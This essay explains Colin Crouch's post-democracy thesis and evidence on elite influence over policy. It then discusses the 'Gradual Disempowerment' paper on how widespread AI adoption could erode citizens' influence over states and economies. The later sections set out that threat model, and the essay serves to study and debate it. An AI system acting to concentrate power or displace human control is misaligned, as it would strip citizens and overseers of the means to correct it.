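# Colin Crouch's post-democracy and the gradual disempowerment of citizens by AI

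## What Crouch means by post-democracy

Post-democracy is the condition of a society that keeps and uses all its democratic institutions while small political and economic elites make the real decisions. Governments still lose elections and leave office, and parties still argue in public, but the argument has less and less effect on what the state does. Colin Crouch, a British political sociologist born in 1944, gave the term this meaning. He taught at the London School of Economics and was later professor of governance and public management at Warwick University's business school. His original argument was about companies, parties and voters, and did not involve artificial intelligence. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and coauthors described a similar danger from AI, in which democratic procedures stay in place while citizens lose their influence over the state.

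Crouch first set out the idea in *Coping with post-democracy* (2000), a 73-page pamphlet for the Fabian Society, a British centre-left organisation. The society's pamphlets usually advise policymakers, but Crouch thought policymakers were part of the trouble. He wrote instead for ordinary citizens, who could do little about the forces at work but could find ways of coping with them. The date of 2000 comes from a library catalogue. *Post-democracy after the crises* (Crouch, 2020) gives 2002, but its German edition, *Postdemokratie revisited*, gives 2000. The Italian publisher Giuseppe Laterza took an interest in the pamphlet, and Crouch turned it into a book, published in Italian in 2003 and in English, as *Post-Democracy*, in 2004.

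### The definition

Crouch told Mark Carrigan in a 2013 interview that he modelled the word "post-democracy" on "post-industrial". People in a post-industrial society still make and use industrial goods, but the drive and new ideas come from other parts of the economy. Similarly, a post-democratic society keeps its democratic institutions and goes on using them, but they gradually become "a formal shell" and the energy passes to small circles of politicians and business leaders. Three years later, in *Post-democracy, post Brexit*, Crouch told Carrigan that by institutions he meant elections, changes of government, free debate and the rule of law.

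Crouch mostly uses the vague word "energy" to mean control of the agenda. He calls a democracy strong when ordinary citizens have, and take, real chances to decide what public debate is about, through discussion and their own organisations. He keeps this standard while granting that no country will ever fully meet it. In *Riflessioni sulla postdemocrazia*, an Italian essay replying to his critics, Crouch (2004) compares political scientists who lower the standard to fit existing countries with a chemist who finds that all known water is polluted and redefines pure water to include the pollutants.

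Crouch illustrates post-democracy with a scene from recent British election campaigns. On the television news, a politician speaks in the middle of a cheering crowd of mixed age, sex and ethnicity, all waving placards that party workers handed out shortly beforehand. Occasionally a camera pulls back to show that the crowd is a handful of people in the corner of a big empty warehouse by the ring road, where nobody goes by chance. The politician has travelled a long way, speaks with feeling and stands among the people instead of on a stage. The event meets every outward requirement of democratic debate, but nobody there is in a position to raise a question that the party would prefer to avoid.

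Crouch placed Western countries "on the road towards" post-democracy. He thought they had not reached it because many citizens could still make new demands and upset the plans of the people who managed opinion. Post-democracy is therefore the far end of a scale, and the question for any country is which way it is moving.

### Two causes

Globalisation is one cause of post-democracy. A parliament can tax, regulate and spend within its own borders. Once capital moves freely and companies operate across many countries, people outside those borders make many of the most important economic decisions, and a good deal of the national argument over economic policy becomes futile. Voters may choose between two parties' economic programmes when neither party could carry out its own. Democracy has not extended across borders to the same degree as the economy. The European Union is the nearest thing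 to a democratic body above the nation-state, and Crouch regards it as much more democratic than other leagues of states but still not very democratic. In the 2004 essay he called European democracy an almost "pure" case of post-democracy because it combines well-developed formal institutions with very low popular participation.

The other cause is the fading of class and religious identities, which Crouch explains in *Post-Democracy and Populism* (2019). He argues that most people are not very political and feel remote from parliament. They acquire a strong political identity only when a social identity that already matters to them has a plain political meaning. Class and religion had such a meaning in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, because people were still fighting over who counted as a full citizen. A worker with too little property to vote knew which party wanted to give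 him the vote. A member of an established church might back the party that would limit the rights of other believers.

Once every adult had the vote, those struggles became stories that parents and grandparents told. Then the industrial jobs that supported the class identities dwindled, and religion lost much of its social importance, though not in the United States. The new classes of the service economy had never had to fight for citizenship, so they could not tell from their own experience where they belonged in politics. Crouch sums up their difficulty in a question: "Who am I, politically?" People who cannot answer it find it hard to organise or to make demands that parties have not already framed for them.

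Together the two changes push politicians away from the social groups that used to support them and towards business leaders, who have stayed organised.

### How power moves

Crouch treats the global firm, a company able to move investment between countries, as the key institution of post-democracy. Its hold over governments begins with the threat to invest elsewhere if its managers dislike a country's taxes or regulations. Ministers who need the investment then have a reason to offer better terms, as do ministers in other countries, and the states end up bidding against each other. The company gains this influence without any law transferring power to it. According to a reader's summary of the book's English edition on the website Daily Kos, politicians are often unwilling to call the firm's bluff. The threat can therefore work even when the managers would never have carried it out.

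Business gains influence over parties because they need money. A party that has lost its roots among industrial workers, for example, can no longer learn what they want from its own members, so it must pay pollsters to find out. It must also pay for the huge media campaigns that keep a passive electorate interested. Crouch argues that every party that wants to stay important comes to depend on big business for these funds, whatever its ideology. He draws the old kind of party as a set of circles, with the leaders in the middle and activists, members and voters around them. He draws the new kind as an ellipse that stretches from the leaders to their advisers and on to corporate lobbyists.

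People can move easily along that ellipse, for example from advising a party to working for a lobbying firm. Crouch told Carrigan that bankers moved back and forth between their firms and government posts in Washington, wrote policies that suited those firms, and so built the financial model that collapsed in 2008. Meanwhile, the media professionals show voters what the book calls a "tightly controlled spectacle" about a few issues that the professionals have picked.

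Lobbying can widen the gap further even while everybody's formal rights are growing. Large companies never become apathetic about politics, because they always want something definite from the state, such as a contract or a privilege. Crouch's example is the right to public information. A law that opens government files to everyone is formally a democratic gain, but if only well-organised businesses have staff who understand how to use it, it puts them further ahead of the rest of the population. Big firms have also started to lobby alone instead of through trade associations, which have to speak for a whole industry, including small firms. Lobbying alone lets a company ask for rules and contracts that suit only itself.

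Firms and the state come closest together in public services. According to Daily Kos's summary of this part of the book, Crouch describes a loop in which a government hands a service to private contractors, its officials lose their expert knowledge of the work, and that loss becomes a reason to hand over more. He calls the resulting state an "institutional idiot".

### The parabola

Crouch pictures the history of democracy as a parabola that rises and then falls. He compares it to industry's share of the economy, which rose from very little, peaked in most Western countries in the 1970s and has since fallen back to about its early level. Those countries have not returned to pre-industrial life, because they have kept the gains of the industrial age. In his view, the prefix "post-" properly refers to something that has passed its peak but whose institutions remain.

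Crouch dates the peak of democracy to the 1930s in the United States and Scandinavia, and to just after the Second World War in most of western Europe. He calls such a period a democratic moment, when professional politicians lose control of the agenda and groups of citizens shape it. Millions of people realised they could have a say and joined parties and other organisations. The powerful were on the defensive, and the political system could not yet manage the new demands. Workers' rights, the welfare state, cheap or free schooling and health care, and redistribution through taxes moved onto the agenda. Crouch thinks some loss of intensity was bound to follow, and that globalisation and the fading of the old identities sped it up.

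In the book, Crouch plotted the strength of active democracy against time. Some critics objected that a falling line showed only a weak democracy, which didn't need a new word. Crouch accepted that his graph needed work and redrew it in the 2004 essay, replacing time with the development of democratic institutions. Participation and institutions grow together until participation peaks. Participation then falls while the institutions, including human rights and rules on government transparency, continue to develop. In a simple decline, both would shrink and the line would turn back towards its starting point.

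This second graph is better because it explains how people could miss the change. An observer who looks only at the institutions will conclude that democracy is at its historical height. As evidence for the falling side, Crouch cited lower turnout, shrinking party membership and more trivial political discussion. These are signs of declining activity more than direct measurements of who holds power.

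It is less clear how long participation and institutions can keep diverging. *The dialectic of democracy*, a scholarly article, highlights Crouch's phrase "irreversible entropy", which sounds final, but Crouch's 2004 essay is more open. He concedes that people who do not watch over their rights will eventually find them under threat, but says the threat might also rouse them, and he declines to predict where the curve goes next.

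### Greece and Italy in 2011

Crouch's fullest example came years after the book, during the European debt crisis. In November 2011 Greece and Italy both changed prime minister without an election. Lucas Papademos, a former central banker, replaced George Papandreou in Greece, and Mario Monti, an economist and former European commissioner, replaced Silvio Berlusconi in Italy.

Crouch uses the choice facing the Greek and Italian parliaments to show "how post-democracy works". In his account, the European Commission, the European Central Bank, the International Monetary Fund and a group of big banks with no official standing had picked the new prime ministers. Unless members of parliament voted for them, their country would receive no help out of the crisis, and both parliaments did so. Nobody had suspended a constitution or closed a parliament, and a majority could legally have refused. But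 the options came from bodies that Greek and Italian voters could not remove, and refusing was close to unthinkable for a government that could not pay its debts.

Crouch says this in a preface and cites no documents there, so the claim that outside bodies chose the individuals rests on his word. The example would still hold if the lenders had only made clear what sort of government they were willing to help.

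Crouch calls this account over-simple, since there were "serious questions over the democratic credentials of the previous governments". He does not elaborate, but his earlier writing raises such questions about Italy. In 2004 he presented Forza Italia, Berlusconi's party, as a model case of the new politics, and added that some of Italy's troubles needed no new word because they were clearly problems of democracy and legality. By Crouch's own standards, then, the Italian government that fell in 2011 was not an example of healthy democracy, so the episode is more useful as an illustration of how outsiders can narrow a parliamentary vote than as a before-and-after comparison.

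### Dictatorship and open attacks on institutions

Under post-democracy, citizens keep their rights, but using them has much less effect. The opposition can still campaign, win and take office, and judges can still rule against ministers. This distinguishes post-democracy from dictatorship, where the ruler abolishes elections, or bans and arrests opponents until elections no longer decide who governs.

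Post-democracy differs from open attacks on courts and parliaments. In November 2016 the *Daily Mail* printed photographs of three British judges under the headline "Enemies of the people" because they had ruled that Parliament was entitled to certain votes on leaving the European Union. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán changed the constitution to bring the courts under political control. Anyone can see attacks like these and organise against them, but post-democracy is hard to notice because it leaves the institutions standing. The populist movements behind such attacks have since led Crouch to revise parts of his account.

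Crouch was reluctant to call governments' response to the coronavirus pandemic in 2020 post-democracy, because the term refers to something subtler than directly stripping parliaments of their power. Governments had kept people in their homes for weeks and persuaded parliaments to give up some of their oversight, which many observers took as further proof of democratic decline.

### A drift that is nobody's fault

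Unlike a coup or a purge, the drift Crouch describes was not planned by anyone. He wrote that nobody was to blame for it "in the normal sense, even those who gained from it", and in 2019 he described its two causes as "neither anybody's fault and neither easily reversed". As the steps above show, people can weaken democracy without wanting to. A manager looks for lower taxes, a minister wants the jobs, a party treasurer has to pay for the next campaign, and a voter stays at home because her parents' party no longer means anything to her.

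Crouch does blame people for particular acts, such as bankers who shaped policy to benefit their own firms. He also faults the belief that governments are incompetent and companies efficient, which politicians across the political spectrum adopted in the last decades of the twentieth century. Better bankers and wiser politicians might have slowed the drift toward post-democracy, but they could not have restored national parliaments' control over global investment or shown voters in new kinds of jobs which party represented them.

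## How well post-democracy describes real democracies

Crouch's thesis contains three claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others. He says that policy follows elites' wishes more than ordinary citizens', that this has grown worse since the middle of the twentieth century, and that the formal institutions of democracy have stayed intact. Political scientists have tested the claim about policy extensively, at least for the United States. There is much less evidence of a long decline, and Crouch has since had to rethink his claim about institutions because of attacks on courts and parliaments.

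### Whose wishes policy follows

In political science, policy responsiveness is how closely government policy follows what citizens want. The best-known study of it is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 survey questions put to Americans between 1981 and 2002 about proposed policy changes, and checked whether each change happened within four years. For each question, they estimated support at the 50th income percentile ("average citizens") and the 90th ("economic elites"), and recorded the positions of 43 prominent interest groups.

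When Gilens and Page tested the views of each group separately, all three predicted policy. The coefficients, reprinted in Omar Bashir's *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), were 0.64 for average citizens, 0.81 for elites and 0.59 for interest groups. A larger coefficient means that a group's support is associated with a bigger rise in the chance of policy change. When Gilens and Page put all three groups into one model, the coefficients were 0.76 for elites and 0.56 for interest groups, but only 0.03 for average citizens, which is statistically no different from zero. They concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence". If so, the United States would already be close to post-democracy.

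The two income groups mostly want the same things, which makes the effects of their opinions hard to separate. Their support for the proposals correlates at 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey errors that affect both groups. Bashir built artificial data in which average citizens had a true coefficient of about 0.4, more than half the elites' figure. In over a fifth of his runs, the method still estimated average citizens' influence at essentially zero. Gilens replied in *Simulating representation* that he and Page had already checked for instability by re-estimating their model on 2,000 random draws, and that the margins of error barely changed.

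Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?* (2017), used the same data to ask the simpler question of which group gets its way when the two disagree. Majorities of the rich and the middle agreed on 89.6 per cent of the proposals. On the other 185, the rich got their way 98 times (53 per cent) and the middle 87 times (47 per cent), a gap that chance could easily produce. But most of the middle's wins came when proposals that the rich wanted failed, in a system where blocking a proposal is easier than passing one. When the rich favoured a change and the middle didn't, it passed 37 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent when the reverse was true.

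The poor did worse. Proposals that only they favoured passed 18.6 per cent of the time, slightly less often than proposals no income group favoured. Of the changes the rich won over the middle's opposition, Branham and colleagues classed 15 as conservative and 8 as liberal, so the rich did not always push policy to the right.

In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, Gilens (2015) recalls that he and Page wrote that ordinary people often get the policies they want, but as "coincident beneficiaries" of what elites want. Crouch judges a democracy by whether citizens can shape the agenda. A public that gets its way only when richer people happen to agree would fail that test, however often it won.

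Whether Americans are in that position is a question about causes, and the newest work suggests that researchers cannot answer it with these data. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) re-examines the practice, in Gilens's earlier research, of analyzing only proposals on which two income groups' support differed by more than ten percentage points. On those proposals, support among people at the 10th income percentile seemed to make no difference to what passed.

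Enns traces this result to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each of two sets of data disappears when the sets are combined. One set holds the proposals that the affluent support by at least ten points more than the poor do. These tend to pass more often, but the poor's support for them tends to be low because it must fall at least ten points below that of the affluent. The other set holds the proposals that the poor support more, which tend to have high support among the poor but pass less often. Within each set, a proposal is more likely to pass the more the poor support it, but this trend disappears when the sets are combined. When Enns added a variable for which group supported a proposal more, the coefficient for the poor rose from 0.02 to 0.33, and the one for the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31.

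That does not prove the poor have influence. In Enns's simulations, the corrected method still gives them a coefficient of about 0.31 even when policy follows only the affluent, because the two groups' opinions are so similar. He finds the 2014 model no more decisive. Its result depends on how much of the agreement Gilens and Page attributed to survey error, and nobody knows the true amount.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?*, asked Enns whether the political conclusion really changes, since proposals still pass more often when the affluent support them more than the poor do. Enns thinks this is an odd sort of advantage. In one of his examples, 17 per cent of the affluent and 6 per cent of the poor supported a cut to Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. By this pattern, the cut was more likely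 to pass because the affluent disliked it less, even though most of them did not want it. Party may also explain part of the pattern. Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019), in *The Party or the Purse?*, studied 49 US Senate votes and found that researchers had overstated the influence of the affluent.

A bigger problem for Crouch's purposes is that the "economic elites" in these studies are not the ministers, lobbyists and managers of global firms he was writing about. According to Enns, a family at the 90th percentile had an income of about $155,000 in 2022, roughly what two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, earn together. The figures for interest groups come closer to measuring the influence of Crouch's elites. When Enns treats the public as a single group, both public opinion and the positions of business groups predict policy, with coefficients of 3.11 and 2.37. The difference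 is too small to be sure of, so organised business appears to influence policy about as much as the opinion of the whole population does. That is a lot of power for a small number of organisations, but it falls well short of making democracy an empty shell.

The studies also cover only proposals included in surveys. If a minister quietly drops a tax because a company might leave, pollsters may never ask about it, so the studies would not count it as a defeat for the public. Enns himself suggests that researchers look at how issues reach the agenda, and Crouch's argument is mostly about that stage.

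In Europe the pattern is similar but weak. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Persson and Sundell, 2023) compared opinion and policy on about 3,000 policies and found a slight advantage for the rich. Studies using Gilens's design in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden also found that policy favoured the affluent, although Enns's criticism applies to work that relies on gaps between groups. Persson and Sundell then tested whether high economic inequality, unregulated campaign finance, weak unions or low turnout increased the advantage. According to PoliticsHome's *The professor will see you now*, none of them explained the differences between countries, which were larger than those between rich and poor within a country. This is awkward for Crouch, because party funding and the decline of organised labour are central to his explanation.

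### The golden-age objection

Gilens's main data begin in 1981, decades after democracy peaked by Crouch's account, so they cannot show whether policy once followed ordinary citizens more closely. Crouch's belief that it did has drawn the objection that many people had little or no part in the democracy of that time. He places the American peak in the 1930s, when southern states kept most Black citizens from voting. Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971, and Spain and Portugal were dictatorships throughout the post-war boom.

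Crouch accepts much of this criticism. In his 2019 essay, he writes that the original labour movement was "essentially a male phenomenon" that saw the problems of all working people through the eyes of male breadwinners. His redrawn graph also lets him accept that women and minorities gained rights after participation peaked and still maintain that mass politics lost strength. He also counts feminism and environmentalism among the movements that could still shock the political elite after the peak.

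Crouch's claim of decline works for industrial workers in western Europe, whose parties and unions lost members and influence. It works badly for a Black citizen of Mississippi, who had more rights and more chance to take part in politics in 1970 than in 1935. The claim is therefore safer when applied to organised workers than to citizens in general.

Direct evidence of a trend is stronger for political contributions than for political influence. *Concentration of Campaign Contributions and the Impact of Wealth* reports that the share of US political contributions coming from the wealthy rose nearly fivefold, and finds that politicians who receive more of this money are more likely to vote in line with wealthy people's interests. This fits Crouch's account of parties that need funds. But some comparative research on taxes and welfare finds that the middle class has kept a steady influence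 over fiscal policy even as market incomes grew more unequal.

Crouch also cites the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index, in which the share of the world's population living in full democracies fell from 13 per cent in 2006 to 4.5 per cent in 2017. The index begins too late to cover the post-war decades, and much of the fall came from the Unit's decision to move the United States down a category in its 2016 edition.

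### Did the institutions stay intact?

The political theorist Adrian Pabst, in *On the Retreat and Self-Erosion of Democracy*, agrees with Crouch that power has passed to small, unaccountable groups, but thinks Crouch pays too much attention to global firms. Pabst's oligarchy also includes politicians, regulators, journalists and police officers who flout rules that bind everyone else, and he treats the scandal over British MPs' expenses as a small part of the problem. He also argues that democracies erode their own principles when elected governments claim new powers in emergencies without a vote, as with the counter-terrorism laws after September 2001 and the bank bailouts of 2008.

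Crouch always counted politicians and their advisers among his elites, so the criticism is partly about emphasis. But his mechanism depends on companies that want something from the state, and it does little to explain why a government would suspend the right to a fair trial. Pabst's account explains such cases better, but it explains the timing less well. Parliaments have always faced ambitious governments and convenient emergencies, so he needs another reason why these would do more damage now.

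Populism is a harder test of Crouch's account. In 2003 he wanted movements from outside the elite to force unwelcome questions onto the agenda, and he named xenophobic populism as one that still could. In 2016, voters in the Brexit referendum and the US election that Donald Trump won put immigration and national control at the centre of politics, against the wishes of much of the political establishment. If voters were merely watching a managed spectacle, they should not have been able to do this.

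Crouch accepts that such a revolt can be good for democracy at first. He likens populists to uninvited guests who burst into a room where others are having a polite conversation, and says that newcomers can hardly enter any other way. The German Greens began as disruptive outsiders but later joined governing coalitions, and some of their leaders became lobbyists for car and energy companies. Other movements reject the courts, parliaments and independent agencies that stand between the leader and "the people", and in those cases the institutions do not stay intact.

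Viktor Orbán's party in Hungary used its two-thirds majority in parliament to rewrite the constitution lawfully. It also came to dominate state broadcasting and purged opposition supporters from public offices. Poland's rulers lacked the majority needed to change the constitution but still brought the courts under political control. Crouch thought the damage in Britain and the United States was limited, and wrote in 2019 that no one saw any risk of Trump trying to prevent future elections. Trump's attempt to overturn his 2020 defeat makes this look too optimistic, although the courts resisted it and he left office.

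Crouch explains the nationalist turn with his theory of fading identities. In his account, national identity remained strong as class and religious identities faded, and migration and terrorism gave politicians occasions to use it. He also used the theory to explain why Spain and Portugal had no major xenophobic party. They became democracies only in the 1970s, after harsh struggles over class and religion, so the old identities had had less time to fade. Both countries have such parties now. Vox entered the Spanish parliament in 2019, and Chega became the second-largest party in Portugal's parliament in 2025. Crouch could reply that the old identities have since faded there too, but his theory is difficult to test if it allows a delay of any length.

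Crouch argues that right-wing populism is no cure for post-democracy but "an extreme extension of it". He points to the Tea Party, an American movement that presented itself as a grassroots revolt while a few billionaires funded it and controlled its policies, and to technology that lets one wealthy source send messages that seem to come from masses of separate people. This is partly right, but it makes his thesis hard to refute. If passive voters are a sign of post-democracy and rebellious voters are a sign of extreme post-democracy, it is not clear what voters could do to count against it. The money also doesn't explain why the messages found such a large audience. He argues more convincingly that a leader who removes the checks on his own power also makes the next revolt harder.

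### From coping to confrontation

In the preface to his 2020 book, Crouch lists three mistakes in his original account. He had concentrated on democratic moments and neglected the institutions that protect democracy between them. He had underestimated xenophobic populism and had not seen that it would intensify post-democratic trends instead of countering them. Finally, he had described feminism as a challenge to post-democracy but complained that the lower and middle classes of post-industrial society had no politics of their own. He had not noticed that some elements of feminism partly provided that politics.

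The mistakes stem from the assumption, which seemed safe around 2000, that the constitutional order would survive. Crouch now says that this order also "disguises post-democracy as democracy". He adds that he was naive about the internet, which he had welcomed as a tool for citizens' groups before it produced giant companies of its own.

Crouch once found post-democracy disappointing but not frightening. By 2020, having revised his account, he considered mere coping "too complacent" and called for confrontation with the movements attacking the constitutional order.

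Crouch's positive remedies are less dramatic. He wants parties, new or thoroughly reformed, to root themselves in real social interests and to listen as well as broadcast. He wants a strong civil society around them, and hopes that women will speak for many men too, because women feel the problems of insecure work, poor care services and balancing work and family more keenly. He would welcome new movements that accept limits on their power, and he argues that opposing populism must not turn into defending corruption. In *The March Towards Post-Democracy, Ten Years On* he also defends public inspection and regulation, because American regulators caught Volkswagen falsifying its diesel emissions when market pressure had not kept the company honest.

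Crouch's latest book is *Exclusion and the New Politics of Hatred* (2026). The title continues a theme of his 2019 essay, which argued that struggles over who belongs explain both the old party loyalties and the new xenophobia. Nothing in it suggests that he has withdrawn his 2020 revisions.

Crouch now counts independent central banks among the institutions that protect citizens from their rulers. Yet in his own account, the European Central Bank was one of the bodies that left the Greek and Italian parliaments with almost no choice in 2011. An institution that voters don't control may protect them from a would-be autocrat, but it may also prevent them from changing economic policy. Crouch offers no general rule for telling when it is doing one or the other.

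## How AI could weaken citizens' hold on the state

Greek and Italian voters had little say over policy in 2011, but their governments still needed them to work, pay taxes and obey the law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what would happen to people's influence if AI removed that need. Its six authors include Jan Kulveit of Charles University in Prague and David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. The paper was published in January, and a shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July. Both versions present an argument about incentives, supported by history and other people's research, and neither reports an experiment.

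### The argument

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states through many small steps of AI adoption, without a sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that these systems mostly produce what people want, which they call "alignment". "Societal alignment" is a clearer name, because "alignment" usually refers to whether a single AI system does what its developers intend. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states and markets serve people fairly well, but that nothing guarantees they always will. They do not claim that these systems are just.

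Their next premise is that two forces keep these systems serving people. Explicit control is influence people exercise on purpose, for example by voting, striking or boycotting. Implicit alignment is the tendency of a system to serve human interests because it depends on human work, taxes and cooperation. A government that wants a productive economy has to keep its people reasonably healthy and educated, even if its ministers care nothing for them. They suspect that implicit alignment matters more than elections, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

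If AI takes over the work, both forces weaken. A strike does little harm to an employer who can replace the strikers with software, and a government has less reason to educate people whose skills it no longer needs. "Gradual Disempowerment" adds that societies already reward some harmful behaviour, such as designing products to be addictive, and that AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. Problems in one system can also spread to the others. For example, a company that grows rich can lobby for weaker regulation and then grow richer. If the economy, culture and the state all drift away from human interests, people could end up unable to command resources or influence events, and eventually unable to feed themselves. "Gradual Disempowerment" classes this as an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

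All of this could happen even if AI systems always did as they were told. Managers and ministers adopt AI because it is cheaper or better, and those who hold back lose out to those who use it.

The main economic loss is wages. About 60 per cent of US national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. People who cannot earn can buy less, which leaves companies with less reason to make what people want. Culture loses a limit on how harmful ideas can become. A movement that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep producing and spreading its ideas without followers.

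### Taxes on people's work

Governments have always needed people's labour, money and military service. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Duvenaud said that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they needed their people. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think similar pressures helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies.

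An invented example shows how taxes give people leverage. A government collects 100 units of revenue, 70 of them from households. Protesters withhold a tenth of the households' payments and demand a concession that would cost the government 5 units. Refusing would cost it 7, so it gives way. If households supplied only 20 of the 100 units and AI companies supplied the rest, the same protest would cost the government only 2 units, and it would refuse. The protesters would have to withhold more than a quarter of all household payments to change its mind.

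The example leaves out that voters can still dismiss the government. A minister who saves 3 units by refusing may lose the next election over it, and a vote counts the same however little tax the voter pays.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who agrees with most of the paper, doubts, for a similar reason, that the link between taxes and representation is crucial. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he recalls Mitt Romney's remarks during the 2012 US presidential campaign about the 47 per cent of Americans who paid no federal income tax. Those people could still vote. Mowshowitz thinks ordinary people's influence comes from what they could do if the government ignored them, such as rebelling or not turning up for work. If he is right, the tax argument matters less, but citizens still lose influence once the government can do without their work.

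Revenue from AI also won't automatically replace taxes on work. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), a study of European welfare states, cites a model by Casas and Torres in which tax receipts fall relative to output as automation advances, because workers bear much of the tax burden and machines replace them. The study's own model suggests that AI could raise tax revenue without making public services easier to afford. To rely on AI for its revenue, a government would first have to tax AI heavily, and in a democracy, legislators who answer to voters would have to pass that tax.

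### Soldiers, police, officials and judges

A government also depends on soldiers and police who can disobey it. If it treats them too badly, or harms the communities they come from, they may overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Individual officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian rulers need people to staff their security forces.

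East Germany needed many people to watch its citizens. Near the end of the regime, its political police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for a population of 16 million, or roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. The economist Lionel Page, who gives these figures in *AI and democracy* (2026), warns that AI could let a government assign an agent to watch every citizen at a fraction of the cost. He also cites research that found local unrest increased the Chinese government's demand for facial recognition technology. Such surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it starts. Kulveit and colleagues regard the threat of protest and revolution as a last resort that has long kept rulers in check.

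Human judgment also softens the law. Officials and judges decide how to apply general rules to particular people, so a clerk can overlook a missed deadline when a family is about to lose its home. AI systems could draft laws, interpret them and decide cases, and the rules might become too complex for people to follow. "Gradual Disempowerment" lists good reasons for governments to want this, since AI officials would work around the clock and take no bribes. They also wouldn't refuse a minister's orders on grounds of conscience.

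But officials can also use their discretion unjustly. Registrars in the American South used theirs over literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, and a machine that applied the same test to everybody would have been fairer. Replacing officials with AI removes a check on the government, but it does not make every decision worse.

### What rentier states show

A rentier state gets most of its income from sources such as oil, so it depends little on taxing its citizens. Such states are the closest existing parallel to the danger the paper describes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who pay no tax take less part in politics, while the government can use its wealth to keep the army and powerful families loyal. Profits from AI could have the same effects as oil revenue.

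*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) takes the comparison further and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia, whose rulers have spent a lot of oil money on public jobs and subsidies for citizens. Saudi Arabia is a better example of how people can live comfortably with almost no say in government.

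Rentier states also differ in how democratic they are. Norway has a huge oil fund and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) groups Norway with Singapore and Abu Dhabi as places where capable governments turned concentrated wealth into public funds. Abu Dhabi is a monarchy, so a government can manage such a fund well without being democratic or becoming so.

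Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, which suggests that established institutions can survive an influx of easy money. This is encouraging for today's democracies, which would also have established institutions when they faced AI. But Norway still taxes its people heavily and needs them to staff its hospitals, schools and army, so its experience doesn't show what would happen if a government stopped needing people for almost everything.

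### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, people remain well off but lose their share of influence over decisions. They might have less crime and better public services. Kulveit and colleagues write that democratic processes "might persist formally but become less meaningful", a condition close to post-democracy. Politicians would still vote on laws but would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. Citizens could complain, but few would understand the decisions well enough to challenge them.

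In absolute disempowerment, people lose so much influence that their basic needs and freedoms are no longer secure. Governments might treat human judgment as a security risk, or AI companies might outbid people for land and energy.

The researcher Tom Davidson disputes that the milder condition is necessarily bad. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from 2025, he argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, so handing decisions to AI systems that serve them well could give them more of what they want, and refusing to do so could be a grave mistake. His disagreement with the paper is partly about whether influence matters for its own sake or only for its results. But even someone who cares only about results needs a reason to expect them to stay good. Citizens who have lost their influence cannot insist on better decisions if the AI systems, or the officials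 in charge of them, start to serve somebody else.

### Why one system may not rescue another

One part of society can restrain another, as when a government regulates companies or public opinion restrains a government. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these connections can also do damage. Tobacco companies, for instance, spent decades using their money to influence politicians and public attitudes.

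Government measures that protect citizens from AI's harms can also give the state more power over them. If AI destroys wages, the government can tax AI companies and pay everybody an income. Citizens then depend on the government for their living, and it no longer needs their taxes. The payments replace lost wages, but citizens have to trust the state more when it has less reason to listen to them. Asking the state to protect people from manipulative AI content has a similar drawback, because officials gain power over what people read and hear.

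Experts on one system tend to assume that another will step in, although all these systems are coming to rely less on people. Kulveit calls this a shell game in *Gradual Disempowerment: Shell Games and Flinches*. He is right that no system will step in automatically, but this does not show that none will. Governments relied on taxes from companies before AI and still had to face voters.

### Could law and ownership protect people?

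Davidson finds the economic argument unconvincing because somebody will own the AI. Even if wages disappear, the profits will go to human shareholders, who can use AI systems to invest on their behalf. If AI systems somehow earned money themselves, governments could tax more than half of it and give the revenue to people. Such taxes are already under discussion. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), US Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a fund, financed by contributions from technology firms, to support workers and infrastructure.

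Duvenaud likes the idea of such protections but doubts that ownership alone is enough. He told Wiblin that English aristocrats had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth, and that kings who once owned everything became figureheads. The kings are a weaker example, because English monarchs lost much of their power through a civil war and a revolution, which were obvious at the time. Duvenaud also concedes that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not keep collecting a small share of the profits forever.

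Ownership offers even less protection to people who own little. Davidson expects only a small fraction of people to hold the valuable assets, and he accepts that governments may neglect citizens whose work has no economic value. He objects mainly to the claim that everybody would lose power, including presidents and the heads of AI companies. He guesses that this happening with AI systems that behave as they should is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power in a few hands or a catastrophe from AI systems that misbehave. This is a serious objection to the claim that humanity as a whole will lose control, but ordinary citizens would lose their hold on the state whether everybody lost power or a few people kept it.

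### Could AI help citizens keep control?

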